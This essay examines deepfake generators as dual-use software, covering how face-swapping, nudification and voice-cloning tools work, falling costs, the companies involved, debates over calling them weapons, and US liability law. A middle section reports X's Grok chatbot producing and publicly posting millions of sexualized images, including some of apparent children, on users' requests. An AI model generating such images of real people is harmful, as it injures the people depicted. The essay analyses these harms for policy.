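# Deepfake generators as weapons: dual-use software and responsibility for its misuse

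## What deepfake generators are and who handles them

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence. The word comes from the username of a Reddit member who began posting face-swapped pornography of actresses in late 2017. A deepfake generator is any software that lets a user make a deepfake, whether or not its developers intended that use. Some generators do little else, such as nudification tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nude or sexual images. General-purpose generators have many ordinary uses, such as drawing logos, but they can also produce compromising pictures of a neighbor.

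*Deepfake Defences* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, sorts harmful deepfakes into those that demean, those that defraud and those that disinform. Most of the first group are sexual images, overwhelmingly of women. The second group includes fake celebrity endorsements and impersonation. In one case, a finance worker at a multinational firm sent £20 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked participants.

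Some lawmakers and campaigners now treat deepfake generators as weapons. Many of the people who make and use the generators say they are tools like any other, and that blame belongs to whoever misuses them. Both positions rest on assumptions about how the software works, how hard it is to use and how many companies are involved between the creation of a model and the harm to a victim.

### How the software works

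Face replacement in video uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces each frame to a compact description of the head's direction, the facial expression and the light. The decoder, trained on many pictures of the target, rebuilds a face from that description. When given the description of a performer's face, it produces the target's face with the performer's expression.

Photo editing now mostly uses diffusion models. As Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), these models add noise to images during training and learn to reverse the process, guided by text. A diffusion model can draw a whole picture this way, or redraw one region of an existing photo to match the skin tone and lighting around it. A nudification tool keeps the person's real face and redraws the clothed body. The photo holds no information about the body under the clothes, so the tool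 generates a guess based on other people's nudes.

Voice cloning applies a similar idea to sound. A model extracts the features that make a voice recognizable from a recording, then uses them to generate speech from any text. Ofcom reported in 2024 that some models needed only a few seconds of speech. It also cited one safety technology firm's estimate that the price of a clone had dropped from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year.

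Where a model runs determines who can control it. With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's servers, where a filter can block it. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, and users can often remove its filters. They can also train it further on pictures of one person so that it draws that person reliably. Hawkins and colleagues found that this took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

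The same methods also have legitimate uses. Disney used face replacement to show a young Luke Skywalker in the series *The Book of Boba Fett*. The satirical web series *Sassy Justice* (2020), from the creators of *South Park*, put Donald Trump's face on a small-town television reporter. In a 2019 charity appeal against malaria, David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. Ofcom cites synthetic voices for people with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, and gives the example of an educator in New Jersey.

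Technology with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use. The term also applies to some more ordinary products. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) lists clothes-changing software, which the fashion industry uses, among the tools that people repurpose for sexual ends. Whether a particular product is dual-use is a separate question from whether its underlying method is.

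### How the skill requirement fell

A programmer on Reddit made the first deepfakes by combining free machine-learning libraries with a face-swapping algorithm, according to Cole (2017) in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*. The results had visible faults, and anyone who wanted to copy him had to understand the code. About a month later, by mid-January 2018, forum members had built FakeApp, a desktop program that ran the algorithm for people without that knowledge, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Lifehacker Australia noted that FakeApp's users still needed a powerful computer and time to spare.

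DeepNude, released in June 2019, eliminated the long wait and the need for a collection of photographs. Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* describes installing the app like any other program and giving it one picture at a time. The app worked only on images of women, and its results were uneven.

Later, users no longer had to install software. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, examined 20 nudification websites as they stood in August 2024. Twelve let visitors sign in with a Google account, and four never required a login, even from paying customers. Phone apps with the same function reached the Apple and Google stores. By 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had counted 181 nudification websites, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 that seemed reachable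 from the United Kingdom, two checked that visitors were adults.

At the end of 2025, users no longer needed to visit a dedicated service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how people on the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photos. Grok did so thousands of times and posted the results directly in the comments, so a single request both created and published the image.

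| Step | Skill and material | Equipment | Time | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit script, 2017 | Working knowledge of deep learning; hundreds of face images | Home computer, preferably with a graphics card | Hours to days | Free software | Cole |
| FakeApp, 2018 | No technical skill | Powerful computer with a graphics processor | Still long | Free software | Lifehacker Australia |
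| DeepNude, 2019 | Installing a program; one photo | Ordinary computer | 30 seconds | $50, or free with a large watermark | Motherboard |
| Paid websites, 2024 | Uploading one photo | Any device with a browser | From about 15 seconds | $0.64 on average, from 6 cents | Gibson and colleagues |
| Grok on X, late 2025 | Typing a short request | An X account | Minutes at most | Free on X until January 9, 2026 | Ding and colleagues |

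One popular measure of the fall in price comes from Gibson and colleagues, who compare the 64-cent average with the $87.50 that creators charged for a commission on Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that closed in 2025. The drop is steep, but this comparison slightly overstates it because the commission bought a custom video, while the website mostly sells still images.

Cheaper tools also seem to have changed who gets targeted. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over six weeks in early 2026. About 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that gap probably reflects where researchers looked, because Mr. Deepfakes, a main subject of the earlier work, allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan has no such rule. Skill still mattered on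 the 4chan board, where a small group of practiced producers filled other people's requests. The most prolific posted 780 items.

### One photo and the companies around it

Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that help people make and share such images, from training datasets to payment processors. An invented case shows how the main ones fit together. Nora, a twenty-year-old student, posts a picture of herself at a birthday party. A classmate sees an advertisement for a nudification tool, pays about a dollar, uploads her picture and shares the result on a social network.

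The chain starts well before the party, with the model developer. Suppose this company trained an image model and released it with open weights. It had never heard of Nora, the classmate or the website, but it knew, or could easily have learned, that people adapt such models to make sexual images of real women. It could have kept the model closed, or kept sexual images out of the training data, which makes misuse harder but not impossible. It could not recall the weights once they were public. It may even be impossible to establish that its model was involved, since, as Ding and colleagues point out, the operators of nudification websites do not say which models they use.

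The next handler is the model host, a public library where developers share models and the variants that users make from them. A host does not see the images people generate with these models, but it can read the labels on the files it stores. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict identifiable people, many of them named after the person, on hosts whose terms forbade sexual images of real people. The host in Nora's case could have searched for such files and removed them, though copies would have survived elsewhere.

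The application maker wrapped the model in a website with an upload button and a price list. It did not know Nora's name, but it knew what the button was for and that every uploaded photo showed somebody. It could have required proof that the person in the picture agreed, or declined to build the application. None of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues examined had a consent check, though seven stated in their terms of service that the person pictured should be an adult.

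Larger firms kept the website running and brought it customers. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, published by Indicator, audited 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Firms like these, and app stores when the tool is a phone app, may know nothing about a given customer until somebody checks or complains, but they can then stop serving it.

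An advertising network has a weaker claim to ignorance because it receives the ad itself. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Indicator reported that at least 5,909 of the ads in its sample promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already flagged to Meta. If the ad that reached Nora's classmate was one of those, Meta could have stopped it with information it already had.

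The payment firm saw a merchant and a small sum, and that merchant may not have been the actual seller. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many websites display familiar payment logos but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. A card company could refuse the seller's business if it identified the seller, but a purchase of cryptocurrency would have given it little information about who that was.

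The classmate knew who Nora was, that she had not consented, and what he meant to do with the picture. Only he could have prevented the image with certainty, by closing the page. The social network, which was the last to learn of the image, could have scanned the upload for nudity, but a nude image alone does not show whether the person consented. Once Nora reported the post, the network knew she had not consented and could take it down, but it could not remove the copies other students had saved.

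### Kinds of responsibility

All of these parties bear some causal responsibility, because without them the image would not exist or would have been harder to make and spread. The friend who took the party photo does too, though nobody would blame her. To be morally responsible, a party must also have known, or had good reason to know, what it was contributing to, and have had a reasonable chance to act differently. The classmate clearly meets both conditions. The model developer is a harder case because it knew nothing about this image but had some influence over thousands like it.

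Legislatures and courts determine legal responsibility, which can lag well behind moral responsibility. In 2019 the attorney Carrie Goldberg told Motherboard that most state revenge-porn laws did not cover deepfakes, because the nude body was not the victim's own.

American statutes reviewed by Ding and colleagues include examples of criminal, civil and regulatory liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and a court may impose a fine or prison. A 2025 Tennessee law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software designed to create abusive sexual material. Civil liability means a lawsuit for money or a court order, usually brought by the injured person but sometimes by a public official. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, meaning design features that prevent misuse. Regulatory liability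 comes from standing duties that an agency enforces, whether or not a victim sues. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline. Most statutes still focus on the user, and five of the 63 state laws in the review explicitly targeted technology companies.

When the law or a critic considers whether anyone besides the user is responsible, much depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker or distributor would expect others to use the software harmfully. The test does not require that the maker wanted the harm or knew of any particular victim. DeepNude is an unusually clear case because its makers applied something like this test to themselves. The programmer told Motherboard that he had always asked himself whether the app could hurt someone, but he still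 released it. His team took it offline four days after the launch. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quoted their explanation: "The probability that people will misuse it is too high."

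## The argument that an easy deepfake generator is a weapon

On February 19, 2026, a committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives took up a bill to ban nudification tools. The bill's chief author, Representative Jessica Hanson, told colleagues that nearly every app store carried such apps and that they should not let "a dangerous tool like this" be "weaponized by more and more predators." The bill became law, and xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued to block it. That August, the state's lawyers quoted Hanson in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and described the law's target as "harmful weaponizations of nudity and the technology that makes those possible."

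Five weeks before the hearing, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), called the Grok images "weapons of abuse, disproportionately aimed at women and girls" in her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) had already used the word in *Deep Fakes*, where they expected some fake sex videos to be "cruel weapons meant to terrorize and inflict pain."

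Kendall, like Chesney and Citron, was talking about the images, and Hanson about a tool that predators turn into a weapon, so none of them quite said that the software itself is a weapon. Calling the generator a weapon requires one of three further claims: that its makers designed it to injure, that it gives an untrained person the power to injure, or that people do use it to injure. One of these claims can be true of an object when another is false. Nobody designs a kitchen knife to injure people, though anyone can injure someone with one, and a ceremonial sword has a shape meant for killing but rarely hurts anybody.

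### Design, power and use

The claim about design fits nudification apps best. Most of them only undress the person in the photo. A lawyer for RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that the apps' advertisements carry slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want," and a company that advertises this way is not relying on the girl's consent. But the makers presumably want to make money more than they want to hurt anyone, and the software would work the same way on a photo of a consenting adult. It would be more exact to say that they designed the app to do something that wrongs the person pictured unless she has agreed to it.

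The weight of that qualification depends on how often the people pictured consent. The Minnesota Attorney General argues that consenting adults lose nothing without these apps, because an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. Chesney and Citron mention that people with certain physical disabilities might put their own faces, and those of consenting partners, into sexual videos, a use this argument does not cover. But that requires a face-swapping tool, not an app that undresses whoever is in the picture.

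The claim about design mostly fails for a general image editor. The British government seemed to accept this when it planned its ban on nudification tools. According to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026), Kendall wrote that the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose is to generate fake nudes without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that such a ban might miss Grok. The claim can still fit a single feature of a general product, such as the "spicy" mode that xAI gave Grok's video generator in August 2025. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes a reporter for The Verge who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, without asking for nudity.

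The claim that an easy deepfake generator is a weapon fits voice cloners even less well. The same model can copy a voice for a fraudster or for someone who is losing the ability to speak, and nothing in its design makes it better suited to fraud.

The claim about power covers all three kinds of software. Molly Kelly, one of three victims who testified at the Minnesota hearing, said a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a pornographic deepfake "in the time it takes to walk between classes." The committee also received material describing similar cases, in which boys in several states had used nudification apps on pictures of girls at events such as school proms, then passed the results around in the lunchroom and on the school bus. The state's lawyers also used xAI's complaint, in which the company wrote that it had designed Grok's image generator "so that anyone can use it."

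This claim is well supported, but it is also true of cars and matches. A more informative measure is how much of the injury the software completes by itself. A nudification app produces a finished sexual image, whereas a fraudster who clones a voice still needs a phone number, a believable story and an account to receive the money. The app therefore gives an untrained person more power to injure than the voice cloner does.

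Testing the claim about use requires counting how often people use these tools for harm. RAINN told the Minnesota committee that 16 nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Visits are only an indirect measure of how many images people made, but such sites offer little else to do. Individual cases show that criminals use voice cloners, but not what share of cloning is criminal. General image editors are usually hard to study because their output is private, but Grok posted its images publicly on X.

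### Grok from May 2025 to January 2026

By May 2025, X users were already asking Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. The practice became a craze in the last week of December. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated from December 25 to January 1. Bouchaud reported in *Grok Unleashed* that 53% of them showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people looked like women.

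Around December 29, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. On December 31 he posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

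Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that Grok's account posted in the first days of January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company knew or was doing. X imposed the first real restriction overnight into January 9, when it began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. In the *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Kendall responded that it was "an insult" for Grok to allow this for anyone willing to pay. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and on January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing.

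### Counting the images

The most widely repeated estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. An AI classifier labeled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The researchers applied that share to all 4.6 million, which gave about 3 million sexualized images, or 190 a minute. They also found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children, and checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18. The same scaling gave about 23,000 such images.

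The sample is large enough that sampling error barely affects the estimate of 3 million. It affects the estimate for children more, because that one is based on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The total depends far more on the definition of "sexualized" than on chance. The researchers counted a photorealistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. A woman in an ordinary bikini on a beach would count, and Musk's picture of himself probably would too. Because the researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photos, they also could not tell whether an image was edited from a real person's photo or showed somebody who does not exist, whether a real person had agreed, or whether the original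 was already sexual.

The center stated these limits, but some who repeated the number left them out. In an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) described the estimated 3 million or so images as "non-consensual," though nobody had measured how many were.

Two other counts show how much the result depends on what is counted. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, used one AI model to look for women and another to look for sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The detection company Copyleaks tried to count only nonconsensual images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives the company's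 conservative estimate for December 31 as roughly one a minute in the stream it observed. That estimate comes from near the start of the surge and covers only part of the output, so it does not contradict the figure of 190 a minute, which also measures something else.

Even on the cautious assumption that only one in twenty of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, Grok would have made 150,000 such images in 11 days. By comparison, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two totals do not measure equal harm, because the forum's videos were explicit and most of Grok's images were probably stills of people in swimwear. Consent is irrelevant for the images of apparent children, although the same broad definition applied to them. Indicator also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material,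 found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

The claim about use therefore holds for Grok on X during those 11 days, when most of the pictures the feature produced were sexualized. That share should not be generalized to other image editors, or even to Grok in an ordinary month. Conger and colleagues' count of Grok's earlier output suggests that far fewer people used the software before its owner publicized it.

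### Injuries to particular people

The three women who testified in Minnesota were victims of the same man, whom they had known and trusted. He had made sexual images of more than 80 women. Kelly, whose husband had been his best friend for 20 years, was six months pregnant when she found out. Her doctors were worried about her, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. Jessica Guistolise testified that he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. She was afraid to leave her house for weeks. At restaurants she still wonders who in the room knows about the images, and she expects to have to tell future employers. Megan Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped to identify and notify the other women.

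This testimony shows how serious such injuries can be, but not how common they are, because supporters of a bill choose witnesses whose stories help it. Much of what the women described, such as Kelly's absence from work and Guistolise's fear of going out, came from knowing that the images existed and not knowing who had them, so a victim can suffer this even if no stranger has recognized her.

Fraud does harm in another way, by deceiving people into handing over money. In the £20 million video-call fraud that Ofcom cited, deepfakes convinced an employee in Hong Kong that he was dealing with colleagues, and he transferred the money. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Chesney and Citron anticipated this type of fraud in 2019, when they suggested that fake audio or video of a hostage could make a false kidnapping claim more convincing.

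### Objections to the word

A gun injures a body directly, while a deepfake generator makes a picture or recording that causes injury when a person sees it, believes it or learns of it. Some people conclude that "weapon" is only a metaphor here. The Minnesota Attorney General answers that an image injures a person's dignity the moment it is created, and that every image has at least one viewer, the user who asked for it.

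We can test this answer on the case of Nora, the student whose classmate undressed her in a photo. Suppose the classmate had looked at the picture once, deleted it and told nobody. Many people would say that he had wronged her, but it is harder to say that she was injured in the way the three women were. If she had found out, though, it would have mattered little to her that the harm came through a picture. Threats and blackmail also work through what a victim sees and believes, and nobody thinks them harmless for that reason. The objection therefore does not reduce the harm, but it does show that the generator causes it less directly than the image does. If the image is the weapon, as Kendall said, the generator is more like a workshop that makes weapons on request.

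The state's lawyers seem to have noticed this, because most of their comparisons are with equipment. They cite court decisions about computer code for 3D-printing guns, drug paraphernalia, and software for breaking copy protection, which one judge had likened to lock picks for burgling bookstores. In each comparison, the product contributes to the final harm only indirectly, and the argument for restricting it is that buyers have few lawful reasons to want it.

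That argument is much weaker for software with many innocent uses. Chesney and Citron describe a law teacher who alters the dialogue of a war film so that a commander and a legal adviser discuss the laws of war, then alters it again to pose another hypothetical. In its complaint, xAI pointed to coloring pages and restored family photographs. Something can have innocent uses and still be a weapon, since people also use guns for hunting and target shooting. But these uses make it misleading to call a whole class of software a weapon because of what some of its users do.

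Another worry is that calling a deepfake generator a weapon leads people to settle on a remedy too early. They tend to think first of controlling who can get a weapon, and both Hanson and Kendall moved directly from the word to a ban on supply. Chesney and Citron took the harms just as seriously but opposed a flat ban on deepfakes. They thought it would cover routine edits and discourage art and teaching, and that officials might use it against parodies of themselves. They preferred liability for particular harmful uses.

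Chesney and Citron also doubted that anyone could control the supply. They compared the spread of deepfakes to that of firearms, which only armies once had and which the public can now buy fairly cheaply. Governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology when it needs a scarce physical ingredient, as nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium. Deepfakes need only knowledge and data, so they expected the technology to spread whatever anyone did. Since 2019 this has largely proved correct, at least for the underlying methods, though apps that take payments and buy advertising are easier to obstruct.

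### Responsibility for actual weapons

Calling these generators weapons would not settle who is responsible for the injuries. Kendall put responsibility on several parties. Individuals commit a crime if they create or request a nonconsensual intimate image, platforms face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and a new offense would apply to companies that supply tools designed to make such images. American law treats the makers of real weapons very differently.

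In the years before 2005, shooting victims and others sued gun companies to make them pay for crimes committed with their products. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, according to *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit* (2025), a law firm's summary. Under the Act's official text on GovInfo, no federal or state court may hear a "qualified civil liability action," and courts had to dismiss any pending ones immediately. The text's definition of that term covers civil suits and administrative proceedings against a gun manufacturer, seller or trade association over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, but the Act does not protect the person who fired it.

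The Act has exceptions, which PolicyRisk lists in plain language. These claims can still go ahead:

- A person directly harmed by a crime may sue someone convicted of supplying the gun while knowing that the recipient would commit a serious crime with it.
- A victim may sue a seller for negligence per se, which means breaking a safety law, or for negligent entrustment. As Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception* explains, the latter requires a seller who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the recipient was likely to use the gun in a way that put people at unreasonable risk.
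- A victim may sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, for example by falsifying records, if the violation caused the harm.
- A buyer may sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- An injured person may sue over a defect in a gun used as intended. If somebody fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, however, the law treats that act as the only cause.
- The U.S. Attorney General may bring enforcement actions.

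In 2025 the Supreme Court considered the exception for knowing violations. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, arguing that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers whose guns ended up with Mexican criminals. An appeals court had let some of the claims proceed, but on June 5 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law. According to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers* (2025), the Court also reasoned that Mexico had complained about industry-wide practices that were lawful in themselves, and had not identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law with the manufacturers'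 help.

The ruling left the exception in place, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reflects. A plaintiff who could show that a manufacturer knowingly helped a particular dealer break the law might still succeed. A discussion draft in the U.S. Senate (2026) would extend the immunity to suits over the unlawful alteration or modification of a gun, "under any theory of liability," while keeping several of the exceptions.

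The Act covers guns, ammunition and their parts, so it does not protect a company whose software makes deepfakes. Campaigners who call a generator a weapon to hold its maker responsible are making an awkward comparison, at least in the United States, because gun makers there have more protection from such suits than the makers of most ordinary products. Toolmakers gain little from the comparison either, since gun makers' immunity comes from a statute that Congress passed in response to lawsuits, not from the nature of weapons.

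Kagan's reasoning about accomplices could apply outside the Act, because it concerns how closely a company must be involved in someone else's wrong to count as an accomplice. It would help the developer of an open-weight model, who, like a gun manufacturer, has no contact with the eventual user and may never learn who adapted the product. It fits Grok poorly, because no independent dealer stood between xAI and the users who asked for the images, and xAI's own system processed each request and posted the result.

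## The argument that it is a dual-use tool, and the tests for telling tools apart

People who hold the dual-use view argue that a deepfake generator is an ordinary tool because it works the same way for harmless and harmful purposes. A program that puts one person's face on another person's body performs the same calculation for a film studio that has hired both actors as for a man who wants a sexual video of a colleague. The two uses differ in consent, which the pictures don't show. It also matters how the output is used later. Someone can use a cloned voice to read a birthday greeting as a joke or to commit fraud by asking an accountant for a transfer. Supporters of this view conclude that the law should judge what people do with the software and leave the software alone.

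The way undressing software works supports the dual-use argument. Photographers use the same redrawing step to repair scratches or remove a stranger from the background. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer-vision researchers have long studied such functions and released models that perform them. A ban on the function would prevent these repairs as well as the nudes. The abuse is also older than the software. People once cut faces out of magazines and taped them onto pornographic pictures, and it would have been odd to hold the scissors responsible. Later, people did the same thing in Photoshop.

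This is a good argument for methods and products with many uses, but it is much weaker for a company that narrows a general method to one use and sells it. Consent is also easier to check than the argument assumes. Gibson and colleagues point out that OnlyFans repeatedly matches verified identities against the people in uploaded content, and that Pornhub reviews every upload by hand. An undressing service could borrow these methods, though it would then hold identity documents that could leak.

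### How undressing websites are built and sold

Gibson and colleagues collected 24 undressing websites from lists kept by nonprofit groups and from articles that rank such services. Four had disappeared by July 2024. The researchers went through the other 20 screen by screen and recorded what each site advertised, what it asked of visitors and how it took payment. They uploaded no pictures because they thought it unethical to give anyone's image to these sites. Their findings therefore describe what the sites promised, which may be more than they delivered.

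Nineteen of the 20 sites specialized in undressing women. Fourteen mentioned only women or girls in their text, and two used phrases such as "your girlfriend." Nine offered to put the person in the photo into a sexual scene. Half of the sites required that person's consent in their terms of service, and seven of these also mentioned consent before the user made an image, but none of them verified it.

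Many of the sites referred to underlying open-source models. Five sold API access, which lets another program send requests and receive images. A buyer could pay between $20 and $299 and open a rival site without training a model.

All 20 sites were businesses. Eight gave visitors a free sample nude, blurred or watermarked heavily enough to make them want to pay for a clean one. In the cheapest paid tier, an image cost 31 cents on average and never more than a dollar. (The 64-cent average given earlier comes from a separate article by the same team.) Eight sites recruited affiliates to bring in customers through tracked links, and the six that disclosed their rates paid 25% to 50% of the resulting revenue. Five sites gave any user two or three free images for recruiting another. Sixteen or 17 sites accepted cryptocurrency (the paper gives both numbers), and four offered a discount for using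 it. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

This doesn't prove what any particular customer did, but a seller who expected the people in the photos to agree would have some reason to mention them, and half of these sellers never did. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the sites appear positioned for making abusive images. Evidence about users supports this conclusion less strongly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analyzed requests for sexual deepfakes and found that many people wanted to control or publicly humiliate the woman in the picture, but people who post requests in public may be crueler than those who quietly pay a website.

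### Copyright law and the video recorder

American courts have spent four decades deciding when a company is liable for copyright infringement by its customers. This is a form of secondary liability, which means responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. The rules do not directly govern fake nudes or cloned voices, but they contain the most developed legal thinking about dual-use products.

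The first major case concerned Sony's Betamax home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used the machine to record their programs. A lower court held Sony liable, finding that infringement was the machine's most conspicuous or major use. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). It borrowed a rule from patent law that lets a company sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe. To qualify, a product need "merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses." Recording a show at home to watch later was enough, and the Court declined to say how much lawful use a less clear case would require.

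The justices also considered people who were not parties to the case. Universal and Disney together supplied well under 10% of television programming, so a victory would have let them restrict the recording of other producers' programs. Fred Rogers, who made the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, testified that home recording was a service to families. People who use image generators to restore photographs or make satire would likewise be affected if a court granted an abuse victim's request to take the software away.

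The comparison with home recording fails because the misuse of deepfake generators has done more harm and is therefore harder to tolerate. Universal and Disney had admitted that home recording had not yet damaged their copyrights, whereas deepfakes have kept women away from their jobs for months.

In 2005 the Court considered the same defense from Grokster and StreamCast, whose free file-sharing software had a much worse record of infringement. A statistician hired by the entertainment companies suing them found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads were infringing. The entertainment companies asked the Court to rule that the Betamax defense does not cover a product used "principally" for infringement. The Court left that question open and ruled on intent instead. Its opinion in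 *MGM v. Grokster* makes a distributor liable for inducement if it promotes the infringing use through "clear expression or other affirmative steps."

The strongest evidence of intent was that both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service known for infringement. They had also not tried to filter copyrighted files, and their advertising revenue rose with the volume of use. The Court said the missing filters and the revenue supported a finding of intent, but neither would have been enough without other evidence.

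Undressing websites closely resemble Grokster. They advertise the wrongful use, do not verify the consent of the people pictured, and earn more with every image. They also court the customers of services that have closed. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, an earlier survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that new tools are often promoted using the notoriety of defunct ones.

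### The rule since March 2026

The present rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices of suspected infringement from record companies over about two years. According to the record companies, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

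All nine justices sided with Cox, seven of them in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. Under that opinion, a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing little to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority apparently rejected an older standard, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

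Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to allowing only two ways to prove it. She thought earlier decisions had not ruled out others, such as the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a competitor cut him off for years of piracy.

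The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound implications for a wide range of online businesses. A company that runs an image generator may gain less from the ruling than Cox did. Cox could identify the account but not the person using it, and it could not directly control what its customers did. The operator of a closed generator, like xAI with Grok, makes each picture itself. The ruling also did not address vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from a wrong and does not use its power to stop it. A generator that charges for each image fits that description better than an internet provider that charges by the month.

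### Devices for eavesdropping, copying and hacking

Legislatures have banned some devices by statute instead of leaving the matter to the courts. The oldest of these bans covers equipment for secret listening. Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994) traces section 2512 of the federal criminal code to Public Law 90-351, a crime-control act of 1968. The official text on GovInfo covers anyone who ships a device knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. It also restricts making and possessing such devices. Because the test concerns design, an ordinary tape recorder is legal even though people can hide one. Its seller can still commit a crime, however, because the section prohibits advertising any device for secret interception, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains. In 2014 the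 seller of StealthGenie, an app for spying on other people's phones, pleaded guilty under this section.

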